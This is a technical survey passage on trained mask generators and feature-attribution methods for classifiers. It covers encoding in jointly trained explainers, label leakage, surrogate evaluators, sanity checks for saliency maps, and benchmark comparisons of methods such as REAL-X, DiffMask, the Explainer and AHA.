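A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose their contributions to a class logit add up, half of them are positive, and the positive ones average 0.01. A mask with the value 0.05 at every positive pixel and 0 elsewhere adds $25{,}088 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 12.5$ to the logit. The mask's average value is 0.025, so a penalty on area barely affects it. A person would see faint speckle over an almost empty image.

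A smoothness penalty, which penalises changes in mask value between neighbouring pixels, is meant to prevent this. The image has about 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels. If the positive pixels are scattered at random, a speckled mask of ones and zeros changes value at about half of these pairs, while a solid square of 60 by 60 pixels changes at only 240. The square therefore receives a much smaller penalty.

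Whether the penalty excludes faint speckle depends on how it adds up differences. If it sums absolute differences, speckle with a value of 0.05 incurs about 2,500, still ten times as much as the square. If it sums squared differences, as Dabkowski and Gal's does, each change contributes only 0.0025 and the total is about 125, less than the square's 240. A squared penalty can therefore fail to exclude the faint patterns it should.

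Coarse masks are a simpler safeguard. On the 28-by-28 grid that Qi and colleagues used, each mask value covers 64 pixels of such an image, so the mask can't select pixels individually. But it also can't outline the evidence any more finely than the grid allows.

Random replacements address a different trick. If the logit is a weighted sum of pixels with weights $w_i$, and $b_i$ is the replacement for pixel $x_i$, then

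$$\sum_i w_i\big[m_i x_i + (1-m_i)b_i\big] = \sum_i w_i b_i + \sum_i m_i w_i (x_i - b_i)$$

When $b_i$ is always green, removing a pixel paints it green, so a mask can raise the logit by removing pixels wherever green increases it. With random replacements, keeping pixel $i$ instead of replacing it changes the logit by $w_i(x_i - \bar b_i)$ on average, where $\bar b_i$ is the average replacement. If that average is neutral, painting no longer raises the logit on average. The term $w_i x_i$ remains, however, so random replacements don't prevent speckle made from the image's own pixels, and a generator for images needs both safeguards.

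Hard masks on text rule out faint values but still allow odd combinations of words. From "The waiter was charming but the soup was cold", a mask can keep "The waiter was" and "cold". If the classifier treats this like "The waiter was cold", the negative logit may rise because of a complaint the original sentence doesn't make. The continuity penalty serves the same purpose here as smoothness. It is higher for the splice than for a single phrase, but a large enough gain in the logit outweighs it.

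Search experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that most of a search's apparent success can come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with masked text. For each SNLI example, they tried random masks within a budget of about 1,000 runs and kept the best. With ordinary classifiers, the chosen fragments gave the predicted label a probability 1.5 percentage points higher than the full text did, averaged over lengths from 5% to 50%. With classifiers also trained on masked texts, the probability was 15.4 points lower than with the full text.

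A trained generator has less freedom than a separate search on each text, as Dabkowski and Gal argued. However, it can easily learn to exploit the classifier's response to blanks if that response recurs across texts.

### Codes shared by two networks

A different failure arises when the predictor trains together with the generator. Hsia and colleagues describe a generator that outputs a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. The predictor learns this code and classifies perfectly, although neither mark is evidence for the label. This failure is called encoding, where the mask conveys the label through which positions it keeps, regardless of the text there.

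*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves that joint training can favour such codes. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are at most as many classes as features, and the penalty grows with each selected feature. The best solution then keeps at most one feature per input. The generator works out the class itself and signals it by the position of the feature it keeps, so selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

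The choice of words in a mask can encode a prediction. A text of 145 words has 146 masks with at most one word and 10,586 with at most two, so two words are enough to signal the probability of the positive class in steps of 0.01%. Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes can also convey uncertainty.

Jethani and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE both train a selector and a predictor together, but L2X keeps a fixed number of features, while INVASE penalises the number it selects. To check the selections, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, to predict the true label from images with each pixel masked at random with probability one half. Since EVAL-X never trains on the selector's masks, it can't learn how they encode the label.

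The test also included REAL-X, the paper's own method. It trains its selector against a predictor that, like EVAL-X, learns only from random masks. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
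| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A single pixel cannot show which of ten digits someone wrote, so L2X's 96.0% must come from encoding the digit in the choice of pixel. INVASE's drop may have a different cause. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation.

Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on chest X-rays by whether each gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. Over 50 images, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. The rankings support the plausibility of REAL-X's selections more than their faithfulness.

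A jointly trained selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will survive, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can leave out troponin and show only the scan or the X-ray, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one is shown. On three synthetic datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs.

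### What freezing prevents

A frozen classifier can't form such an agreement with the generator, because its weights are fixed. Training the generator can't change the classifier's logit for a lone comma or make it associate commas with "negative". In POST-EXP, the mask also doesn't need to encode the class, because the user has already named the class for each generator.

The generator can still learn to select a lone comma if the frozen classifier happens to give it a high logit for the negative class. It would be exploiting an existing quirk in how the classifier responds to unfamiliar input, not creating one. Freezing the classifier therefore doesn't protect against blanks or adversarial patterns, and may even make them more important, because the classifier is never trained on masked texts. Jethani and colleagues divide earlier trained explainers into those that risk encoding and those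 that, like Dabkowski and Gal's, query a classifier on inputs unlike its training data.

Freezing also doesn't make the selection uninformative. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which positions the method chose helps to predict the label even when one already knows the values there:

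$$P(y \mid x_S = a,\; \text{selection} = S) \neq P(y \mid x_S = a)$$

A one-word generator for the positive class can meet this definition without collusion. Suppose 100 reviews contain "fine", and 60 of them are positive. Fifty of the 100 also contain a stronger word such as "wonderful", and 45 of those are positive. The generator selects "fine" only in the other 50, of which 15 are positive. A review that contains "fine" is therefore positive 60% of the time, but a review whose rationale is "fine" is positive only 30% of the time, because the generator selects "fine" only when the review has no stronger word.

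This leaves the frozen classifier's logit for "fine" unchanged, but it distorts tests that train a new model on the rationales, because the new model can learn what the choice implies. One such test is ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features from the training data and retrains the classifier. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) also criticizes ROAR for an unrealistic assumption, which it considers the main reason many popular methods did no better than random in the test.

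In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024), Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, EVAL-X and a score based on Jain and colleagues' snippet classifier can all fail to rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly. Under their definition, non-encoding explanations contain all the informative inputs used to produce them. They also had a large language model explain the sentiment of film reviews, and its explanations were encoding even when they prompted it for non-encoding ones.

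### Asking a surrogate instead

REAL-X's predictor is a surrogate, a model that stands in for another and is trained on partly masked inputs. A surrogate addresses both unfamiliar inputs and collusion, because it is trained only on masked inputs and learns nothing from the generator's choices. FastSHAP, which *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) includes in its comparison, also uses a surrogate. It trains a network to output Shapley values for each class, so that the scores of the kept features plus a constant add up to the surrogate's probability for the masked input.

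Methods therefore differ in which model scores the masked input:

| Model that scores the masked input | Methods |
|---|---|
| The frozen classifier | POST-EXP, Dabkowski and Gal's generator, I-GOS, MaRC, LIME, SHAP |
| A predictor trained jointly with the selector | L2X, INVASE |
| A surrogate trained on random masks | REAL-X, FastSHAP |

A surrogate for a frozen classifier learns from the classifier's output probabilities $p(\cdot \mid x)$ on full texts. Training minimises

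$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid m \odot x)\big)$$

where $q$ is the surrogate and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible surrogate returns the classifier's average output over all texts that share the kept words.

This average can give credit to words the classifier ignores. Suppose the frozen classifier gives the negative label 90% when a review contains "Friday" and 20% otherwise, and that 80% of reviews with "crowded" also contain "Friday". From "crowded" alone, the surrogate predicts $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 76\%$. The classifier would give 20%, assuming it handles the blanks sensibly. For a review that contains "crowded" but not "Friday", a surrogate-based generator could present "crowded" as strong evidence for the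 negative label, and the engineer would look for a fault in the wrong place.

Hase and colleagues make the same objection to EVAL-X, that a separate model may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model that does the task. A surrogate trained on true labels instead of the classifier's outputs can differ from the classifier even more, because it then models the data. Checking that the two models agree on full texts, as Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath did for accuracy, is sensible but doesn't test whether they agree on masked texts.

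A surrogate can also be given inputs unlike those it was trained on. Masking each of MNIST's 784 pixels with probability one half nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 pixels. EVAL-X was therefore almost never trained on an image with only one pixel left, so the 11.4% for L2X is an extrapolation, though the conclusion may still be right. In a 145-word review, the same procedure rarely leaves fewer than 54 words, but a 10% rationale has about 15. The surrogate should therefore be trained on many short selections, just as Hase and colleagues train the classifier itself on them.

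EVAL-X worked well when there were few features. With 11 features, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets, and the AUC under EVAL-X was within 0.03 of the AUC under those models.

Hsia and colleagues found that a high EVAL-X score is easy to get. They took only the predicted label from a classifier and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training set. Ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, and 100 words gave 92.4%, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues count this as undetected encoding. But unlike commas, words such as "wonderful" are real evidence about the label, and EVAL-X measures that correctly, although it can't determine whether the classifier used them.

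### Leaving out the other side

Even if the classifier handles gaps perfectly and no network has learned a code, a rationale can still mislead by leaving out evidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath give the example of a hospital discharge note that says "pt denies chest pain". The patient's probability of readmission might be 55% given the whole note, but appear to be 80% without the word "denies". They call it label leakage when a class appears more likely from the rationale than from the full input because contrary evidence is missing.

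They distinguish class-dependent methods, which produce different scores for different classes, from class-independent ones, and prove three lemmas:

1. If a class-dependent method explains the true label, its selections can predict that label better on average than the full input does.
2. No class-independent method can do this.
3. If a class-dependent method explains the predicted label, it can make that label look more likely than it is for some inputs.

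The proof of the first lemma uses an input with two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The label is positive with probability $x_1/2 + 1/4$, which is 30% when $x_1 = 0.1$. The method may show only one feature. If the true label is positive, it shows the constant, which contains no information and leaves the probability of a positive label at 50%. If the true label is negative, it shows $x_1$, which gives the negative label a probability of 70%. Because the method shows whichever feature makes the true label more probable, the probabilities for the two labels add up to 120%.

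The second lemma holds because a selection computed from the input alone can't contain more information about the label than the input does. The predicted label is also computed from the input, so explaining it can't improve predictions on average, but can make them overconfident. Suppose 55% of a group of patients are readmitted, and every rationale suggests an 80% chance of readmission. The average log-probability of the true outcome falls from −0.69 to −0.85, because the rationales are badly wrong about the other 45%.

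Gradient-based methods leak in the same way when computed for one class. Signed gradient × input for readmission would probably give "denies" a negative score, so highlighting the top-scoring words would omit it. Jethani and colleagues classify integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad as class-dependent, along with LIME and SHAP. Leakage is therefore no reason to prefer a saliency map to a generator.

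They tested ten methods on three medical tasks: detecting a heart conduction fault from electrocardiograms (ECGs), grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and predicting readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. For each input, they kept the top-scoring features, varying the share kept from 0% to 100%, and had a surrogate predict the label.

On all three tasks, many of the class-dependent methods, when explaining the true label, selected features that gave it a higher average log-probability than the full set of features did. Leakage could cause this, but the surrogate could also be more accurate on small selections. Jethani and colleagues estimated the size of the surrogate's error from class-independent methods, which can't leak on average. The excess was smaller for those methods, so leakage is probably the main cause, though it may not be the only one.

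### Matching the whole distribution

Their remedy is to prefer selections that keep the probabilities of all classes close to those for the full input. For a generator with a frozen classifier, this would mean minimising

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid m \odot x)\big)$$

plus the usual penalties. If the full restaurant review gives 82% positive and "wonderful" alone gives 95%, the divergence is 0.11. Adding a complaint that brings the probability back to 82% reduces it to zero.

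SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL apply this idea to Shapley values. Their closest class-dependent counterparts are SHAP-S and FastSHAP, which use the same kind of surrogate. The table gives the log-probability of the true label, averaged over all selection sizes, with the class-dependent methods explaining the predicted label. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | ECGs | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
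|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | – |
| Integrated gradients | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |

Matching the distribution helped most for FastSHAP on retinal images, where the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct grade rose from about 16% to 25%. On discharge notes, the class-dependent versions were slightly ahead, but all the typical probabilities there were 53% or 54%. REAL-X, which also considers the whole distribution, did best on ECGs and poorly on retinal images, and it failed to train on the notes at any of the five penalty settings. In theory, a method that matches the distribution should score best. The existing ones don't optimise the score directly, which may be why they don't always do so.

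The remedy has a drawback that these averages don't reveal. Suppose a review contains strong praise and an equally strong complaint, and the classifier gives each label 50%, as it does for a blank text. The empty mask then matches the distribution perfectly and incurs no penalty, so the generator would return nothing for the review in which the engineer most needs to see both sides. When it does return words, it doesn't indicate which label each one supports.

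### When one-sidedness is the purpose

A defender of class-wise rationales can reply that they are meant to be one-sided. The engineer asked for the best case for the negative label, and a list that also included the praise wouldn't answer her question.

Jethani and colleagues accept this when the class is the same for every input. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules stop bacteria from growing. A chemist designing a better molecule needs to know which parts raise the predicted probability that it stops growth, and a balanced selection would be less useful. Similarly, an engineer might ask for the complaints in every review. The selections of a generator for one fixed class depend only on the text, so by the second lemma they can't leak the true label on average. Jethani and colleagues leave open how best to evaluate such explanations.

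The reply fails when the label determines which rationale people see, as it does in the 2019 test with human readers. With factual rationales, a reader who guessed whichever class the highlight favoured would score well even if the full review were evenly balanced. The readers' scores therefore measure how well a highlight points readers to its class, not how well it conveys the classifier's decision.

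It also fails when a reader sees only the evidence for the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues describe a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model's predicted risk of death is 52%. If the highlights include only the findings that raise the risk, she misses those that lower it, some of which could change the treatment.

Showing the rationales for all classes side by side would fix this, but Jethani and colleagues doubt that readers can combine them reliably. Combining them seems manageable with two labels if the display includes the probabilities for the full text. The engineer might see that the classifier gives the positive label 95% on the positive rationale, the negative label 75% on the negative rationale, and the two labels 82% and 18% on the full review. The probabilities for the two rationales add up to 170%,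 which shows that neither rationale is a summary of the review.

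## Comparisons with gradient-based methods

Instead of training a generator, the engineer could apply gradient × input or integrated gradients directly to the frozen classifier. Training is worthwhile only if it gives better explanations. The 2019 experiments didn't compare POST-EXP with any saliency map, so the evidence has to come from other studies, whose results depend heavily on how they measure explanation quality.

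### Removing and restoring the top-ranked parts

Most tests rerun the classifier on altered inputs. An insertion curve starts from an empty input, restores the tokens or pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and records the probability of the class after each step. A deletion curve starts from the full input and removes them in the same order. If $m^{(k)}$ keeps the $k$ highest-scoring of $K$ tokens, the averages of the two curves are

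$$\text{ins} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c\big(m^{(k)} \odot x\big), \qquad \text{del} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_c\big((1-m^{(k)}) \odot x\big)$$

A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Suppose the earlier contributions for "Service slow but food wonderful and cheap" add up to the log-odds of the positive label, and a blank text has a 50% probability of that label. If words are restored in order of signed gradient × input, "wonderful" comes first and raises the probability to 88%, then "cheap" raises it to 94%. "Slow" comes last and lowers it from 96% to 83%. The insertion score is 0.93 and the deletion score is 0.26. Ranking by absolute value puts "slow" second, which worsens the scores to 0.80 and 0.53. Maps that discard the sign therefore do badly on these tests. For an additive classifier, no ranking can beat signed gradient × input, because its top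 $k$ words always have the largest possible sum of contributions.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test a single rationale instead of a ranking. Sufficiency is the fall in the class probability when only the rationale remains, $p_c(x) - p_c(m \odot x)$, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the rationale is removed, $p_c(x) - p_c((1-m) \odot x)$, and should be high. The rationale "wonderful" and "cheap" has a sufficiency of $0.83 - 0.94 = -0.11$ and a comprehensiveness of $0.83 - 0.23 = 0.60$. The sufficiency is negative because the rationale leaks the label by leaving out "slow", but this still counts as a success under the metric.

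### The advantage of training for the test

Training a generator to raise the log-odds of a class at a given mask length optimizes sufficiency at that length. A good sufficiency score therefore shows that training worked, but not that the classifier relied on the selected words in the full text. For example, if the classifier gives the negative label a high probability for the spliced fragment "The waiter was cold", that fragment improves the score as much as a real complaint would. Gradient × input is not optimized for sufficiency, so some of a generator's lead over it may come only from the match between the generator's training objective and the metric.

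The advantage is smaller for insertion and deletion. POST-EXP learns which tokens to keep at one length, and its objective does not determine the order within the kept or removed tokens. Insertion and deletion use the full ranking and ignore the mask's cutoff. For the negative class of "not bad", gradient × input gives "bad" −1 and "not" −3. A threshold would keep neither word, but "bad" correctly ranks above "not", so the insertion and deletion scores are as good as those of the best mask.

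### Object outlines and randomised weights

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline that people drew around an object, without running the classifier. A faithful map can fail these tests, as the polar bear example showed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the classifier. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputes the map after each layer. The second trains another classifier on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels, and compares the two classifiers' maps. A map that hardly changes can't help anyone find a fault in what the classifier learned.

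Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should when the model's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. It had done about as well as the plain gradient in Dabkowski and Gal's localisation test, so that test had not revealed the problem. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also points out that methods can do very well on the usual measures and still fail randomisation tests.

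The outline of a bird remained visible in the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the originals. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. A black pixel has the value 0 and scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the shape of a handwritten digit remains visible in the map. The signed scores, however, lost almost all their correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were random. The signed result matters more for rationales because the sign determines whether a word belongs in one.

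*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the images. It uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, and compares the maps of trained classifiers with those of a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both produced maps that highlighted the relevant object and looked different from the random network's, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

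The weight test must be changed to apply to a trained generator. A POST-EXP generator receives only the text, so randomising the classifier after the generator has been trained can't affect its masks. The engineer would have to train a new generator against the randomised classifier. If the new masks still outlined objects, the outlines would have to come from the generator or the training data, because the randomised classifier would have learned nothing. Training the new generator takes as much computation as training the original, and neither of the two image studies below reports such a test.

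### One mask for every class

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a generator that outputs a mask for every class in a single pass. They call it the Explainer. A photograph can have several labels, so during training they take the highest value at each pixel across the masks of the labelled classes. This gives a combined mask $m$, and the masks of all the other classes give a second combined mask $n$. The loss has four parts:

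- **Cross-entropy on the kept part.** From $m \odot x$, the frozen classifier should detect every labelled class and no others.
- **Entropy on the rest.** From $(1-m) \odot x$, the classifier should be as uncertain as possible.
- **Area.** The loss grows with the average values of $m$ and $n$. Each labelled class's mask must also cover at least one set share of the image and at most another, which the loss enforces by sorting the mask values, as LimitedInk does.
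- **Smoothness.** The total variation uses absolute differences, not the squared ones in Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

The Explainer has the architecture of DeepLabV3, a network normally used to outline objects. Stalder and colleagues trained it from scratch so that it would have no prior training on hand-drawn outlines. They fine-tuned VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as the classifiers on two collections of everyday photographs, VOC-2007 and COCO-2014, and then froze both networks.

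One experiment tested whether the masks are specific to a class by masking photographs of one class with the mask for another and running VGG-16 on the result. The table shows the average probability of "cat" for photographs that contain a cat. Its last column gives the result for Dabkowski and Gal's loss combined with the Explainer's architecture. RISE scores pixels by running the classifier on many randomly masked copies of the image.

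| Mask applied | Explainer | Grad-CAM | RISE | Dabkowski and Gal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Cat | 60.6% | 43.7% | 49.6% | 72.6% |
| Dog | 6.3% | 9.0% | 41.9% | 59.2% |

The Explainer's cat mask preserved more of the probability than Grad-CAM's, and its dog mask removed nearly all of it. The Explainer also preserved the right class better than Grad-CAM for cars, dogs and people, but not for bottles (15.3% against 16.1%).

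Some of this contrast follows from the loss. When a photograph has no dog label, the dog mask only adds to the area penalty, so training pushes it towards empty. An empty dog mask on a photograph of a cat therefore doesn't show that the classifier detected nothing dog-like. With only two classes, counterfactual rationales would be empty, as they would with Dabkowski and Gal's false labels.

Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with hand-drawn outlines, using 210 photographs from VOC-2007 and 1,000 from COCO-2014. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of pixels that the mask labels correctly. The second is the overlap, which is the area that the mask and the outline share as a percentage of the area that either covers. Extremal perturbations and iGOS++, a later version of I-GOS, both optimise a mask for each image.

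| Mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.3 / 0 | 66.3 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 |
| Whole image | 33.7 / 33.7 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 29.6 / 29.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 70.5 / 28.8 | 68.5 / 30.8 | 66.3 / 25.6 | 67.3 / 24.8 |
| RISE | 57.0 / 28.6 | 57.4 / 28.4 | 52.4 / 25.5 | 55.1 / 26.0 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.9 / 35.0 | 61.4 / 34.9 | 57.0 / 29.2 | 56.9 / 29.8 |
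| iGOS++ | 70.2 / 24.1 | 69.2 / 24.3 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 69.6 / 21.6 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 59.6 / 39.9 | 50.8 / 36.5 | 39.2 / 31.2 | 41.4 / 30.8 |
| Explainer | 74.6 / 38.0 | 73.6 / 34.2 | 69.9 / 31.6 | 65.3 / 27.4 |

The Explainer has a clear lead in localisation only on VOC-2007, where it gets the most pixels right. On COCO-2014, an empty mask gets more pixels right than any of the methods, because the objects cover only about 30% of the average photograph. A mask of the whole image has a better overlap than Grad-CAM in all four columns, and a better overlap than the Explainer for ResNet-50 on COCO-2014.

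A third score takes the classifier into account. It is the logarithm of the mask's area minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled classes in the masked image, so lower is better. iGOS++ scored best in all four settings, and Grad-CAM beat the Explainer in three of them (−1.41 against −1.32 for VGG-16 on VOC-2007, for example). Stalder and colleagues object that the score favours very small masks, while they also want to show less important regions. The objection is fair, but these results still give little evidence that the Explainer finds the regions the classifier relies on better than Grad-CAM does.

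### A task with a known answer

In their main test, De Cao and colleagues use a task for which they could work out what the classifier relied on, so they need neither outlines nor masked scores. Their method, DiffMask, also differs from POST-EXP in that its generator receives the frozen model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. Small networks at each layer output a decision to keep or remove each token, and one decision to remove a token is enough. DiffMask replaces removed tokens with a learned vector instead of zeros.

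They use hidden states to avoid a fault they call hindsight bias. A search may find that a token is unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when processing the full input. In their test, the model receives a sequence of up to ten digits and a pair of digits, such as 8 and 1, and must decide whether the sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 5, a single 8 is enough to get the right answer. But the model is right more than 99% of the time, which it could not be without counting both 8s and 1s.

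The model is a small network built for the task. Its first layer processes each digit separately, together with the pair, and a recurrent layer then processes the sequence. When De Cao and colleagues plotted the first layer's outputs, the digits to be counted separated cleanly from the rest. They concluded that the first layer filters and the recurrent layer counts, so a correct explanation gives equal weight to the hidden state of every 8 and every 1, and none to the others.

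They measured the distance from this answer with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap. In the five-digit example, putting all the weight on one 8 gives a divergence of 0.32.

| Method | Average divergence from the correct answer |
|---|---|
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Schulz and colleagues' method (adds noise) | 0.18 |
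| Guan and colleagues' method (adds noise) | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| Exact search for the smallest sufficient set | 0.27 |

This is the strongest result for a trained generator over integrated gradients, because the correct answer doesn't come from human annotations or from a score that the generator optimises. But it is also a favourable case for DiffMask, because the hidden states already separate the relevant digits from the others, so a small network that receives those states can easily learn which digits to keep.

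The result doesn't apply to POST-EXP, whose generator receives only the input. POST-EXP also has a different goal. A generator for the answer "more 8s" would probably keep the 8s and drop the 1, because the 1 counts against that answer. It would meet its objective but fail the test, since the model also used the 1.

Sharing one generator across inputs was essential. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask to a single sentence for a sentiment model, it removed every hidden state at every layer, because the learned replacement vector had adapted to that sentence and could produce the right output by itself. This is an extreme form of the overfitting that Dabkowski and Gal attribute to per-image masks.

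For BERT, a full-sized language model, there is no known correct attribution to compare with. Removing 46% of the tokens left the F1 score for sentiment almost unchanged (38.3%, against 37.9% before), and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five training runs. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues give an example that asks where a football team practised before the Super Bowl. An exact search kept only the answer, "Stanford University", and dropped even the question. DiffMask also kept the question, the word "practice" and the other places and names that could have been the answer. Integrated gradients showed no clear pattern. De Cao and colleagues suspect this is because a vector of zeros is a poor baseline for words. Individual examples like these illustrate the difference between the methods but do not measure it.

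### Training on insertion and deletion

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a generator on the test scores themselves. Their method, Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score. The difficulty is that both scores depend on sorting the pixels, and a small change in a pixel's score usually doesn't change the order, so the gradient is zero. AHA replaces the sorting with a smooth version:

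1. It averages the map's scores within each cell of a grid, which has between 7 and 28 cells per side. The size and position of the grid change at random during training.
2. It compares each cell's score with a list of evenly spaced target values, one for each rank, and adds random noise.
3. It rescales the rows and columns of this table in turn, for 30 rounds, until each adds up to about 1. Each entry is then the degree to which a cell holds a rank.
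4. It adds up the first $k$ ranks to get a soft mask of the top $k$ cells.
5. It runs the frozen classifier on the images with these cells inserted or deleted, for 16 values of $k$, and backpropagates through the result.

Working with cells reduces the number of classifier runs and makes it harder for the generator to exploit single pixels. A further penalty discourages isolated peaks in the map.

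For a new image, AHA can output a map in one pass or refine it first. Refinement takes a few gradient steps on the same objective for that image, updating only the last part of the generator. With refinement, AHA combines amortisation with a short search on each input.

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of square patches. They averaged the results over three replacements for removed pixels: black, grey and a blurred copy of the image. The table shows results for the predicted class. The average drop is the percentage by which the class probability falls when the image is multiplied by the map. This measure is close to a sufficiency test.

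| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 20.4% | 0.006 |
| Bidirectional attention | 0.160 | 0.596 | 28.5% | 0.254 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
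| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

LeGrad and bidirectional attention adapt gradients to transformers by using the attention weights. TIS runs the classifier on many subsets of the patches, and MDA optimises the insertion and deletion scores separately for each image.

AHA beat all four gradient-based methods on all three measures, even without refinement. TIS had a better insertion score than AHA until AHA took three refinement steps, and TIS still had the lowest average drop after that, though AHA doesn't train for this measure. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, the refined AHA had the lowest average drop, and TIS was marginally ahead on insertion (0.609 against 0.608).

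On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score (0.627) than AHA did even with refinement (0.608), so training on a measure doesn't guarantee the best score on it. AHA had a far better deletion score, 0.158 compared with 0.275 for Grad-CAM.

Insertion scores depend heavily on the test set-up. MDA scored lower than TIS in the table (0.611 to 0.638), but well above it in the set-up that MDA's developers use (0.856 to 0.761), which has 5,000 selected images and a different blurring method. AHA scored slightly higher than MDA there as well (0.862). Changing only the replacement from black to blur raised unrefined AHA's insertion score from 0.569 to 0.666, a bigger difference than its average lead over integrated gradients.

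Schinagl and colleagues checked two measures outside the training objective. ROAD fills removed regions with a noisy interpolation of their surroundings, so the shape of the hole reveals less. Unrefined AHA scored best on it (0.555, against 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA). MAS depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and MDA did better there, by 0.497 to 0.471. The ROAD result makes it less likely that AHA merely exploits its own objective. However, both measures remove parts of the image and rerun the classifier, and neither comparison includes a gradient-based method.

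### The classifier's evidence or the generator's knowledge of objects

AHA's maps follow the edges of objects much more closely than the blocky maps of methods that score whole patches. But most of its generator is DINOv3, a large vision network pretrained on other images. Schinagl and colleagues keep it frozen and train only the layers that turn its features into a map. The sharp outlines could therefore come from DINOv3, even if the classifier relies on a patch of fur or the background.

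Schinagl and colleagues applied a generator trained for one classifier to a different classifier. They measured the insertion score minus the deletion score on correctly classified images.

| Classifier under test | Method | Trained or optimised for it | Made for the other classifier | After three refinement steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.715 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/16 | MDA | 0.624 | 0.473 | – |
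| ViT-B/32 | AHA | 0.723 | 0.683 | 0.737 |
| ViT-B/32 | MDA | 0.708 | 0.612 | – |

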